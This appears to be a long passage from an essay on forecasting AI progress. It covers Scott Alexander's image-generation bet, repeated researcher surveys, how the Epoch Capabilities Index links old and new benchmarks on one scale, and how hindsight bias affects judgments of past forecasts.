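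Alexander claimed victory that September in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He thought Google's Imagen had got the cat, llama and basketball prompts right. Google did not let Imagen draw people, so he had replaced them with robots in the prompts and accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. Another Google model, PARTI, got two prompts right in ten tries and a third on the eleventh. Google had announced Imagen in May, so by Alexander's account AI had probably met the three-year criterion before he made the bet.

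Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that hires people to evaluate AI output, asked ten of its raters to judge each picture. Most accepted the cat. They split evenly over the llama because some thought the bell looked like a globe. None saw a farmer in the picture meant to show one. The cat prompt was also ambiguous, since the man looking at "a cat wearing a top hat" could be the one wearing the hat. Surge AI concluded that the bet should continue. Alexander withdrew his claim, apologized to Vitor and added the episode to his public list of mistakes, according to the archive page *Edwin Chen*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 242*, he still maintained that Imagen's pictures were "some evidence" for his view.

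The gradings over three years were as follows:

| Date | Model | Prompts correct | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

Other people were forecasting the bet by then. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) made Surge AI's founder, Edwin Chen, the judge. The Metaculus community gave a 90% chance of yes, and users of prediction markets gave 62%. Chen (2024) ruled in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that the models had fallen short, which infuriated some traders. A forecast of 90% on an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score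 of 0.81. The forecasters may have overrated the models, or they may have underrated how strict Chen would be, and we can't tell which from the score. People also disagreed about later pictures. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave that model four out of five, based on only four pictures per prompt.

GPT-4o ended most of the argument by getting all five right on the first try. Gwern accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander's victory post said that "we agreed" to let robots stand in for people. Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms, claimed victory, withdrawn the claim and claimed it again, all without consulting him. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander agreed that this was bad behavior and apologized.

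Alexander won the bet, but his original forecast of "a few months" was badly wrong. The first pictures he later graded as passing dated from December 2024, two and a half years after the bet, though a reader said a Google model had already passed that September. The bet's deadline allowed three years, so the win alone doesn't show that his original forecast was wrong.

### What the pictures proved

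In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus congratulated Alexander on beating Vitor but denied that success on five prompts showed mastery of compositionality, the ability to combine parts as a description requires. Marcus is right about how Alexander described the bet, since Alexander opens his victory post by calling it a bet that AI would "master image compositionality", which the terms did not require. Alexander also admits in the post that GPT-4o failed on a longer prompt with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper, a raven and a key.

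Marcus also argued, in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, that public examples make a poor test because developers can train on them. The five prompts had been online for three years. Alexander answered that GPT-4o did equally well on new prompts of similar difficulty. One reader tried slightly altered versions of examples Marcus had used in 2022, including a horse riding a cowboy, and the model drew them correctly. So training on the exact prompts is unlikely to explain the result.

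The result counts against Vitor's claim that the problem was AI-complete, since nobody thought GPT-4o had general human ability. If he replied that "truly solving" the problem means handling descriptions of any length, then five short prompts could not have tested his view, and he should not have accepted them as the terms. Vitor and Marcus cared about whether models understood the pictures, but the bet could only settle whether models would keep making one conspicuous kind of mistake.

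Public questions were less of a problem in a bet on economics exams. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan graded ChatGPT's answers to one of his midterms and gave it a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett, who had written the Metaculus question on MATH, that no AI would get A's on at least five of six of his exams by January 2029. Two months later GPT-4 got an A on a midterm too recent to have been in its training data, and Caplan admitted he was surprised. One A was not enough to decide the bet, but it was strong evidence against the view that had led him to make it. New exams also let an examiner change the questions while keeping the same standard, which Alexander's five fixed prompts did not allow.

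Barnett had taken the opposite side in another bet, when he and Tamay Besiroglu bet against people who expected very rapid progress. The two would win if at most one milestone on a list occurred by the end of 2025. The list included benchmark scores, a robot that handles dishes at near-human speed and a sharp fall in the errors of Tesla's self-driving software. In a comment under Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett later wrote that they would very probably lose "unless something weird happens", such as researchers no longer publishing results on the benchmarks. They could therefore have won because researchers had switched to other tests, even if AI had advanced just as fast.

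He gave two reasons for his likely loss. He had underestimated how fast AI would progress, and he had not noticed that the milestones he chose would be met if past trends merely continued. Because of the second, the bet did not quite test whether progress would be unusually fast.

### The same milestones three years apart

Surveys can fix a criterion too, by asking about the same milestones again. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed machine learning researchers in late 2019 about 18 milestones from a 2016 survey. They fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves to find the date by which the group saw a 50% chance of success:

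| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2019 survey | Outcome by January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players at Angry Birds | Mid-2020 | Late 2022 | Not met |
| Beat the best human players at poker | Mid-2021 | Not asked | Met in July 2019 |
| Beat the human benchmark on Atari games | Late 2033 | 2024 | Met in March 2020 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2059 | 2034 | Not met |

In both surveys, the milestone researchers expected soonest was for the video game Angry Birds. Its date moved a little over two years later between the surveys, but the criterion also changed, so the shift doesn't necessarily mean that researchers had become more pessimistic. In 2016 a milestone counted as met once it was "feasible", meaning that a well-funded lab could do it within a year if it chose to. In 2019 somebody had to have done it and made it public. The survey team changed the wording so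 that they could score the forecasts, because nobody can observe what a lab could have done.

Because the new standard is harder to meet, an earlier date in 2019 must reflect a real change of view, while a later one may reflect only the delay between a task becoming possible and someone doing it. By that reasoning, the move from 2059 to 2034 for a bestseller shows a change of view, but the move for Angry Birds may not. Thirteen of the 18 milestones moved earlier. However, the two surveys mostly drew on different people, the 2019 survey had about 37 forecasts per milestone, and whether the differences were statistically significant depended on the test used.

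The two milestones that AI had met both came early, poker by about two years and Atari by more than thirteen. Milestones that come early are the first to resolve, so a list of resolved milestones will make forecasters look too cautious even if they didn't underestimate AI overall. Across the whole list, the 2016 respondents had expected about four milestones to be met by January 2022, with a 95% range of one to seven. Only two were met, so the respondents were, if anything, slightly too optimistic, though two is well within their range.

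Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed 2016 respondents and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. Under the 2016 definition, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, this group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Newly recruited researchers, who answered about a somewhat weaker definition, gave 2060, almost the same as the 2058 of the full 2016 sample. Comparing only those last two dates would suggest that opinion was stable, but the people who answered both times may have become more skeptical.

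### Leaving it to a judge

A question can also rely on a person's judgment instead of a particular test. One question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

Bostrom can consider evidence that nobody could have listed in 2022, and the question will remain usable however many benchmarks are retired. But the forecasts concern Bostrom as well as AI, and he may become stricter as AI improves or not say anything clear enough to count. Someone who expected very capable AI by 2030 could reasonably have given a low probability because philosophers tend to be careful with definitions.

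The two possible outcomes also differ in how much they would show about the forecasters. If Bostrom does not affirm it, the Brier scores will be 0.0001 for the superforecasters and 0.0081 for the experts, a negligible difference. If he does, the scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, and both groups will have been badly wrong.

Relying on one person to judge a bet also has practical risks. When Alexander wanted a ruling on Imagen 3 in late 2024, he could not reach Chen and had to let the bet continue. Metaculus has a second, more demanding question about general AI, which can be settled in three ways. A system can demonstrate all the required abilities, its developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it has them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces these criteria.

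The last two routes allow the question to be resolved even if nobody runs every test. But they bring back some of the discretion that written criteria are meant to remove. A company that wants credit for building general AI has an interest in making such a statement, and the author, who has one of the three votes, also picks the two experts. Manifold's question about "weak AGI" by the end of 2025 was to be settled by agreement among industry experts, and one user declined to bet, saying that such experts are biased.

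## Putting old and new benchmarks on one scale

Written criteria can settle a bet, but a forecaster can't use them to compare a score on an old test with a score on its successor. Researchers try to make that comparison using systems that took both tests. METR's time horizon is one common scale, though Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead combines scores from dozens of existing benchmarks into one number for each model. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams.

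### How linking works

The index assumes that every model has a single capability *C*, and that every benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Scores change fastest around that point, at a rate set by the slope, and very slowly near either end.

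Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 0, and both it and its successor have a slope of 1. An older system scores 88% on the old test, so its capability is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. The same system scores 12% on the successor. Since ln(0.12/0.88) is about −2, the successor's difficulty is about 2 units above the system's capability, or about 4. A newer system scores 50% on the successor, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, about 4.

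| | Old test (difficulty 0) | Successor (difficulty 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Older system (capability 2) | 88% | 12% |
| Newer system (capability 4) | 98% | 50% |

The formula predicts the newer system's score on the old test, so there is no need to run the system on that test. The same gain of 2 units raises the score by 38 points on the successor but only 10 on the old test. To someone who followed only the old test, progress would seem to slow drastically.

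The calculation depends on the older system having taken both tests. If no system had taken both, we could add 10 to the successor's difficulty and to the capability of every system tested on it, and the formula would fit the scores equally well. One shared system is enough here only because the example assumes the slope. If the successor's slope were 2, a score of 12% would put its difficulty at 3. A second shared system would determine the slope. For example, a system with a capability of 3 would score 27% on the successor if the slope were 1, but 50% if it were 2.

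Real data are messier, so researchers estimate all the numbers together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and two of its researchers co-wrote the paper. The team's program started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The program had no information about release dates or computing power, so it could not build in an upward trend.

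Scores alone can't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so the researchers gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 and measured everything else relative to it. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

The slope itself helps forecasters estimate how quickly scores on a benchmark will rise. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI-1 with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. The two have the same estimated difficulty, but a model must gain about 13 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI-1, and about 35 points to do so on WeirdML. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that takes 11 months on ARC-AGI-1 and two and a half years on WeirdML.

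### How well the trend has held

Ho and colleagues found that the best models had gained about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If that trend continued, the best model would reach about 4.4 units by October 2028. To interpret that score, they fitted a formula that converts capability into METR's time horizon, and it gave a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula is exponential, so an error of a tenth of a unit changes the predicted horizon by about 45%.

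They also checked what the method would have predicted in September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived. It would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They chose that date as close to the worst case, so the miss is weak evidence about ordinary years. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the trend fell to 0.42 units a year and the underestimate grew.

The first real test of the paper's trend came after publication. The live index uses a different unit, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models were 0.84 units apart in the paper, so its trend is about 13 index points a year. Extended from GPT-5's release in August 2025, that trend predicts about 161 for June 2026 and 166 for early November.

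Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on Epoch AI's index in June. No model had beaten that score by the end of August, although Epoch AI's trend line had risen to 165. A forecaster could have taken this for the start of a slowdown. On November 11, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. The trend line from September gave about 168 for that date, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, so the record was at the top of the range. But Epoch AI had changed how it calculates the index a week before the announcement, which may explain some of the difference.

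### Evidence of acceleration

To look for a change of pace, Ho and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to the capabilities of the best models and used a program to find where the lines should meet. The slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024, an increase by a factor of 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2 they had set.

They tested the procedure on simulated data. It usually detected a sudden doubling in the simulated models' rate of improvement within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time when there was none. In an online summary, Ho and colleagues promote the method as a possible early warning system and give the detection time but not the false alarm rate. With so many false alarms, a single detection justifies little more than a closer look.

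With more data available by September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to record-setting models with and without reasoning. The reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year and the others by 6, which seems to show that reasoning models more than doubled the pace of improvement.

The scores behind the slower line did not rise steadily. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus barely passed it almost a year later with 126.5. Over the following year, the record for models without reasoning rose by 11 points, to GPT-4.5's 137.6, so these models were already improving almost as fast as reasoning models later did. GPT-4's score has a 90% interval from 121 to 130, so the first year may have been less flat than it looks. Still, the pattern fits a break in early 2024 better than one caused entirely by reasoning models, the first of which came out that September.

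### One number for many abilities

A single scale is open to the objection that AI systems don't have a single capability, since a model can be excellent at programming and poor at interpreting images. Epoch AI's main defense is that a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. Across 17 benchmarks with enough shared models, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was still 0.68 for pairs of benchmarks from different subject areas.

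Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to score higher than a single scale predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. They cite an analysis by Greg Burnham that found a second dimension in the scores. He called it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which reduces the problem for questions about one of those fields.

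This weakness matters more when benchmarks are changing. If test makers write mostly coding and mathematics problems while developers train models mainly on code and mathematics, the common scale will gradually shift toward measuring those skills. Models' scores will then rise faster even if their other abilities improve no faster than before. The break in 2024 could partly reflect such a shift.

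Ho and colleagues tested whether their trend depended on the choice of benchmarks. They dropped some at random, refitted the model and repeated this 100 times. The median trend was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as before, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64, so a handful of unusual benchmarks can't be responsible for the trend. But random deletion leaves the mix of benchmarks much the same, so it can't rule out a gradual shift in that mix towards what new models do best.

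A high score on the index still measures only benchmark performance. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November trial in which staff gave six models real tasks from the organization's work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

### Thin links

Benchmarks that are years apart in difficulty share few useful systems. Any system that does reasonably well on the easier test scores near zero on the harder one. Data published by Epoch AI include five models that took both GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and a mock version of the AIME, a US mathematics competition. If both tests had a slope of 1, each model would give its own estimate of how much harder the competition problems are:

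| Model | GSM8K | Mock AIME | Implied difference in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 90% | 1% | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 3% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | 4.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82% | 4% | 4.7 |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini did about equally well on the word problems. Their scores on the competition problems differ by six points, which moves the estimate by two units. In the middle of the curve, the same difference would move it by only a quarter of a unit. No model in these data was tested on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, so the two are linked only indirectly, through the mock AIME and other tests.

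The real index estimates slopes and uses many more benchmarks, so its links are more reliable than the ones here. It also excludes models with too little useful data. According to Epoch AI, a model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after adjusting for guessing and known errors. This rule helps make the models' index scores more reliable, but a new benchmark can still enter the index when nearly every model fails it.

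Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them and most results come from the flat end of the curve. The estimates should improve as stronger models take the tests. Until then, anyone who uses a new benchmark's estimated difficulty to forecast when models will master it is likely to pick too late a date.

### When the linking system was also the filter

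Linking has a further problem with filtered tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, which is now in the index. GPT-4o helped to filter its questions, so it should score lower on the finished test than an equally capable model that wasn't used in the filtering. The formula doesn't account for the questions having been chosen against GPT-4o, so it treats the model's low score as a result of the test's difficulty.

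In the worked example, the older system scored 12% on the successor. Suppose the successor's makers had removed questions that system could answer, so that it scored only 3% while other systems of the same capability still scored 12%. If the older system is the only one linking the two benchmarks, the successor's estimated difficulty is about 5.5 instead of 4. The newer system, which scored 50%, then appears to have gained 3.5 units when it really gained 2.

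Running the newer system on the old test would do little to expose the mistake. The predicted score on that test is 98% for a capability of 4 and 99.6% for a capability of 5.5, a difference that a few badly written questions could hide. Linking the tests through models that played no part in the filtering works better. With enough of these models in the data, the filter models' unusually low scores have little influence on the estimate.

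The paper's reference test, WinoGrande, was also filtered, but with RoBERTa. The main analysis covers only data from 2023 onward, so RoBERTa doesn't link any benchmarks in it.

### Selective reporting

Developers choose which results to announce, so a scale built from their announcements could be biased. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk. It runs many tests itself and takes others from independent leaderboards, which report results whether or not they are favorable.

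Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* largely supports this reply. Of the 59 benchmarks listed, Epoch AI runs 13 itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for 14. Those 14 are mostly older tests such as MMLU, GSM8K and WinoGrande. Any cherry-picking should therefore mainly inflate older models' scores, which would make later progress look slower than it was.

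To check for this bias, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers had reported at least once with benchmarks that none had reported, using only benchmarks from 2024 or later. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, or about two and a half months of progress. Random divisions of the same benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the result was not statistically significant. But with only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could easily have missed a bias of that size. It also can't distinguish selective reporting from developers training harder for the benchmarks they report.

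### An arbitrary unit

Epoch AI admits that a score of 150 means nothing by itself. But it says the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150.

That claim depends on the logistic curve. In the worked example, moving from 50% to 88% on a test and moving from 88% to 98% both count as 2 units. On a straight line, the first step would be almost four times as large as the second. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line that levels off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. The data are good evidence that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4, but they can't establish by themselves that equal steps on the scale are equal gains in capability. Claims that progress has sped up by a particular factor have to assume this.

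Many people found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but Ho and colleagues estimated that it was larger on this scale, at about 1.0 unit compared with 0.6 for the earlier step. They suggest that people had grown used to the progress through the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, such as GPT-4o and o3. They also warn that their estimates for early models are especially unreliable.

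Comparing the unit with METR's time horizon gives it some meaning. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, which agrees with METR's recent estimates. METR's time horizon is now one of the 59 benchmarks in the index, so this agreement is no longer independent confirmation.

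### When the index itself changes

The index has no maximum score, so it can't saturate as long as Epoch AI keeps adding harder tests. But each addition can change the scores of old models, because Epoch AI fits all the data together. A new result for one model can change the estimated difficulty of a test, and therefore the estimated capability of every other model that took it.

In an early version of the index, with 147 models and 39 benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.1 scored at most 140.6. By September 2026 its score was 144.4, a rise equal to about three months of progress at the recent pace. Grok 4 gained only one point over the same period. Some of these changes may have occurred because the index now takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across all its settings.

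Corrections to benchmarks also affect the index. Epoch AI estimates that 40% of the problems in the original FrontierMath Tier 4 had errors, and it rescales old scores so that the highest achievable result counts as 100%. This raises GPT-5.4 Pro's score from 38% to about 63%, so the record's rise to 88% on the corrected problems is about 25 percentage points instead of 50. The adjustment assumes that models earned no credit on the faulty problems. When a model has scores on both versions, the index uses only the newer one, so the two versions are linked through other benchmarks.

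The largest revision came on November 4, 2026, when Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) explains that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are still fixed at 130 and 150, so the uncertainty for every other model is about its position relative to those two.

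Within two weeks, a reader, Tim H (2026), reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new method's results depend on the limit set for perfect scores. The method can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. With a slope of 1 in the method's formula, a score of 99.9% puts a model 6.9 units above the test, while 99% would put it only 4.6 units above. A model's other scores partly limit this effect, but perfect scores are becoming common among the leading models, whose positions matter most to forecasters.

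Artificial Analysis, the independent tester, handles succession more simply. Its Intelligence Index averages the scores on a chosen set of tests, and the company changes the set from one version to the next. In an average of ten equally weighted tests, replacing one on which a model scores 90% with one on which it scores 30% would lower the model's index by six points, although the model hasn't changed. Epoch AI's method would instead attribute most of the drop to the harder test. An average is easier to check and needs no assumptions about the shape of a curve, but scores from different versions don't form a trend unless the company also runs the older models on the new set.

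A forecasting question about either index therefore has to name a version. For Artificial Analysis, that means a fixed list of tests, which the company may stop running. Because Ho and colleagues published their code, a question about Epoch AI's index could instead specify that code, the two reference models and the rules for including new scores. Anyone could then run the calculation on the closing date, even if Epoch AI had since changed its method.

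## Does replacing benchmarks produce hindsight bias?

The Epoch Capabilities Index can put WinoGrande and FrontierMath on one scale, but it can't show how hard people thought either test was before models passed it. People have to consult old forecasts or rely on memory to know that. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people tend to remember their forecasts as closer to the outcome than they were. This bias might be stronger when a harder test has replaced the one the forecast was about, but psychologists didn't design their experiments to test that.

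### Learning how a war ended

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the founding experiments on hindsight bias. In the first experiment, students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four were false.

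Students who read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. False reports had the same effect. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won put the probability of that outcome at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who read no ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons using four events, and in every one, students who read that an outcome had happened rated it more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won rated the relevance of the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.28 among those who read no ending.

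In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the ending. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely. In the third, students guessed the answers of other students who had read no ending, and the increase was 8.7 points.

The third result applies to readers of old AI forecasts. Hypermind's low MATH forecast for 2022 can seem careless to someone who knows about Minerva, because it now seems obvious that forecasters should have watched for extra training on mathematical text.

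### What students remembered about Nixon's trips

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, studied people who, unlike those students, had forecasts of their own to remember. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students at two Israeli universities gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Between two weeks and several months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to repeat those probabilities, or to reconstruct them if they had forgotten. The students then marked which events they thought had happened.

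For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had, compared with about half if their errors had been random. For events they believed had not happened, 57% erred mostly towards lower probabilities, which could easily be chance. For events that had happened, the bias was more common after three to six months (84% of students) than after two weeks (67%), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

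The line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the median answers implies that someone who had given 20% to an event that happened would remember giving about 61%. If the event did not happen, they would correctly remember giving about 20%. The 61% is rough because few of the events that students considered unlikely took place.

Making a forecast did little to reduce the bias. The researchers also asked students who had made no predictions what they would have said before the trips, and found about the same bias. Someone who answered an AI survey in 2021 may therefore recall their earlier expectations no more accurately than someone who never took part, unless they look up their answers.

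Misremembering a forecast can also stop people from correcting their mistakes. In Fischhoff and Beyth's example, someone gives an event a 30% chance, it happens, and they later remember having given it 50%. They decide to prepare better for events they rate at 50%, so the next event they rate at 30% surprises them again. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence thought the findings matched its analysts' experience, since analysts rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised by events they follow.

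### The size of the effect

Later research points to a modest bias. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are close once converted to the same unit. A difference of 0.39 means that a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

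Guilbault and colleagues also found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions, so hindsight bias about AI results may be smaller than average. Effects were no smaller in studies that tried to reduce the bias. According to the review *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might reduce it.

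FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded, finding an average effect of 0.60 among 890 people. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. The other failed replication, from 2024, has a similar title and a nearly identical sentence about its null result, so the two may describe one experiment. Seda and colleagues repeated the experiment in which people are asked to ignore an ending, so their result is weaker evidence against the bias in the Nixon study, where people misremember their own forecasts.

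### When a change of mind is justified

Raising a probability after learning the outcome can be correct. Fischhoff and Beyth describe an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each color, so the chance of blue on the next draw is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, the chance of blue should then be higher, because the draw is evidence about the mix. If every mix was equally likely at the start, the new figure is 4/7, or 57%. It would be a mistake, however, to claim that one would have said 57% before the fifth draw.

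People can justifiably revise their beliefs and also misremember what they first thought. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to estimate the sugar content of foods, gave them some of the true values, and then asked them to recall their first estimates. The recalled estimates moved towards the true values, and this bias went along with better estimates for new foods. An earlier study of country populations found the same pattern, and its participants also showed the bias when they had learned only the populations of other countries.

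A researcher who misremembers what she once said about MATH may still have learned enough from studying how models beat it to forecast FrontierMath better.

### How experts defend a failed forecast

Experts have a reputation to protect, which gives them another reason to remember their forecasts as better than they were. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' political and economic forecasts for almost 20 years. In *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Collins summarizes how the experts responded when they were wrong. Many claimed to have given the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. Others said that they had nearly been right, or that they had made the right mistake because it was better to be safe. Some thought the questions covered too short a period for long-term trends to show. People who had started out confident in their forecasts ended up doubting that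 forecasting was worth much.

Such defenses are sometimes correct, so they need checking. Hypermind's forecasters could call their 2022 MATH forecast a near miss because Google published Minerva on the last possible day, but timing can't explain why their forecasts for later years were also too low. Another check is whether people excuse others' errors as readily as their own. Experts who called their own error a near miss almost never said the same of others whose predicted event had not happened.

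Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones. Foxes forecast better and were less prone to hindsight bias. When a result surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, given their earlier statements. Hedgehogs changed theirs by 19% of the required amount, and in some exercises they moved in the wrong direction.

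### Two reactions to a passed test

When AI passes a test, some people say it was bound to happen, which may be hindsight bias. Others say the test never showed intelligence, a reaction called the "AI effect". Pamela McCorduck described this effect in *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of the field, as a pattern in which critics stop counting an ability as thinking once a computer has it.

To show that someone exaggerates how predictable a pass was, we need the probability they gave it beforehand. Showing that they have downgraded its meaning requires an earlier statement of what they thought a pass would prove. Written bets usually include the probability but not the statement. Steinhardt made such a statement in 2021, when he wrote how impressed he would be by a system that solved half of the MATH problems.

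Hindsight bias and moving the goalposts can occur separately. A skeptic may correctly remember giving a result a 5% chance but deny that it means what they once said it would. An enthusiast may wrongly claim to have expected the result all along and treat it as proof that general AI is close.

### A test using likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a pass supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of a pass if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of a pass if it is false. Suppose a forecaster thinks models have an 80% chance of passing a certain test this year if general AI is near, and a 20% chance if it is far off. The ratio is 4, so a pass should quadruple her odds that general AI is near. If she starts at 30%, her odds rise from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of about 63%.

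A model then passes, and researchers discover that a narrow method is enough. The forecaster decides that a pass was 60% likely even if general AI is far off:

| | Chance of a pass if general AI is near | Chance if it is far | Ratio | Overall chance of a pass | Chance that general AI is near, given a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 80% | 20% | 4 | 38% | 63% |
| Revised figures | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 66% | 36% |

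She changed one number, which made the pass look both more predictable and less informative. So both reactions from the same person don't prove bias.

The revision is learning if the forecaster didn't know that a narrow method would work, and hindsight bias if she has found out nothing new about the method and has only forgotten that she once said 20%. Many cases fall in between, because people often knew that a narrow method was possible but thought it unlikely. They should still revise when it works, but also admit that they had underrated it.

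Her final belief is not enough to tell these cases apart. If she kept her original figures but, like Tetlock's hedgehogs, moved only 19% of the required distance from 30% to 63%, she would also end up at 36%.

Someone who discounts passes on a test because narrow methods can achieve them should also give less weight to failures on that test. On the original figures, a failure is four times as likely if general AI is far off as if it is near. On the revised figures, it is only twice as likely, because models often pass either way.

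### Winograd schemas and ARC-AGI

Nobody wrote down both probabilities for Winograd schemas or the ARC-AGI series, so the test gives only rough answers. Levesque and his colleagues implied a high ratio when they presented a pass as strong evidence of thinking, and the 2022 retrospective effectively lowered it. Most of that change counts as learning, because it came in response to new results about how models had passed. The creators had heard warnings years earlier and could have chosen a lower ratio from the start. However, they don't appear to have misremembered their old position.

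The case of ARC-AGI-3 is less clear. If passing is necessary for general AI but not sufficient, a pass might be 95% likely with general AI and 60% likely without it. A pass would then be only 1.6 times as likely with general AI as without it, but a failure would be eight times as likely without it as with it. The benchmark's makers can consistently give more weight to a low score than to a high one if they explain this in advance, and Chollet had partly done so.

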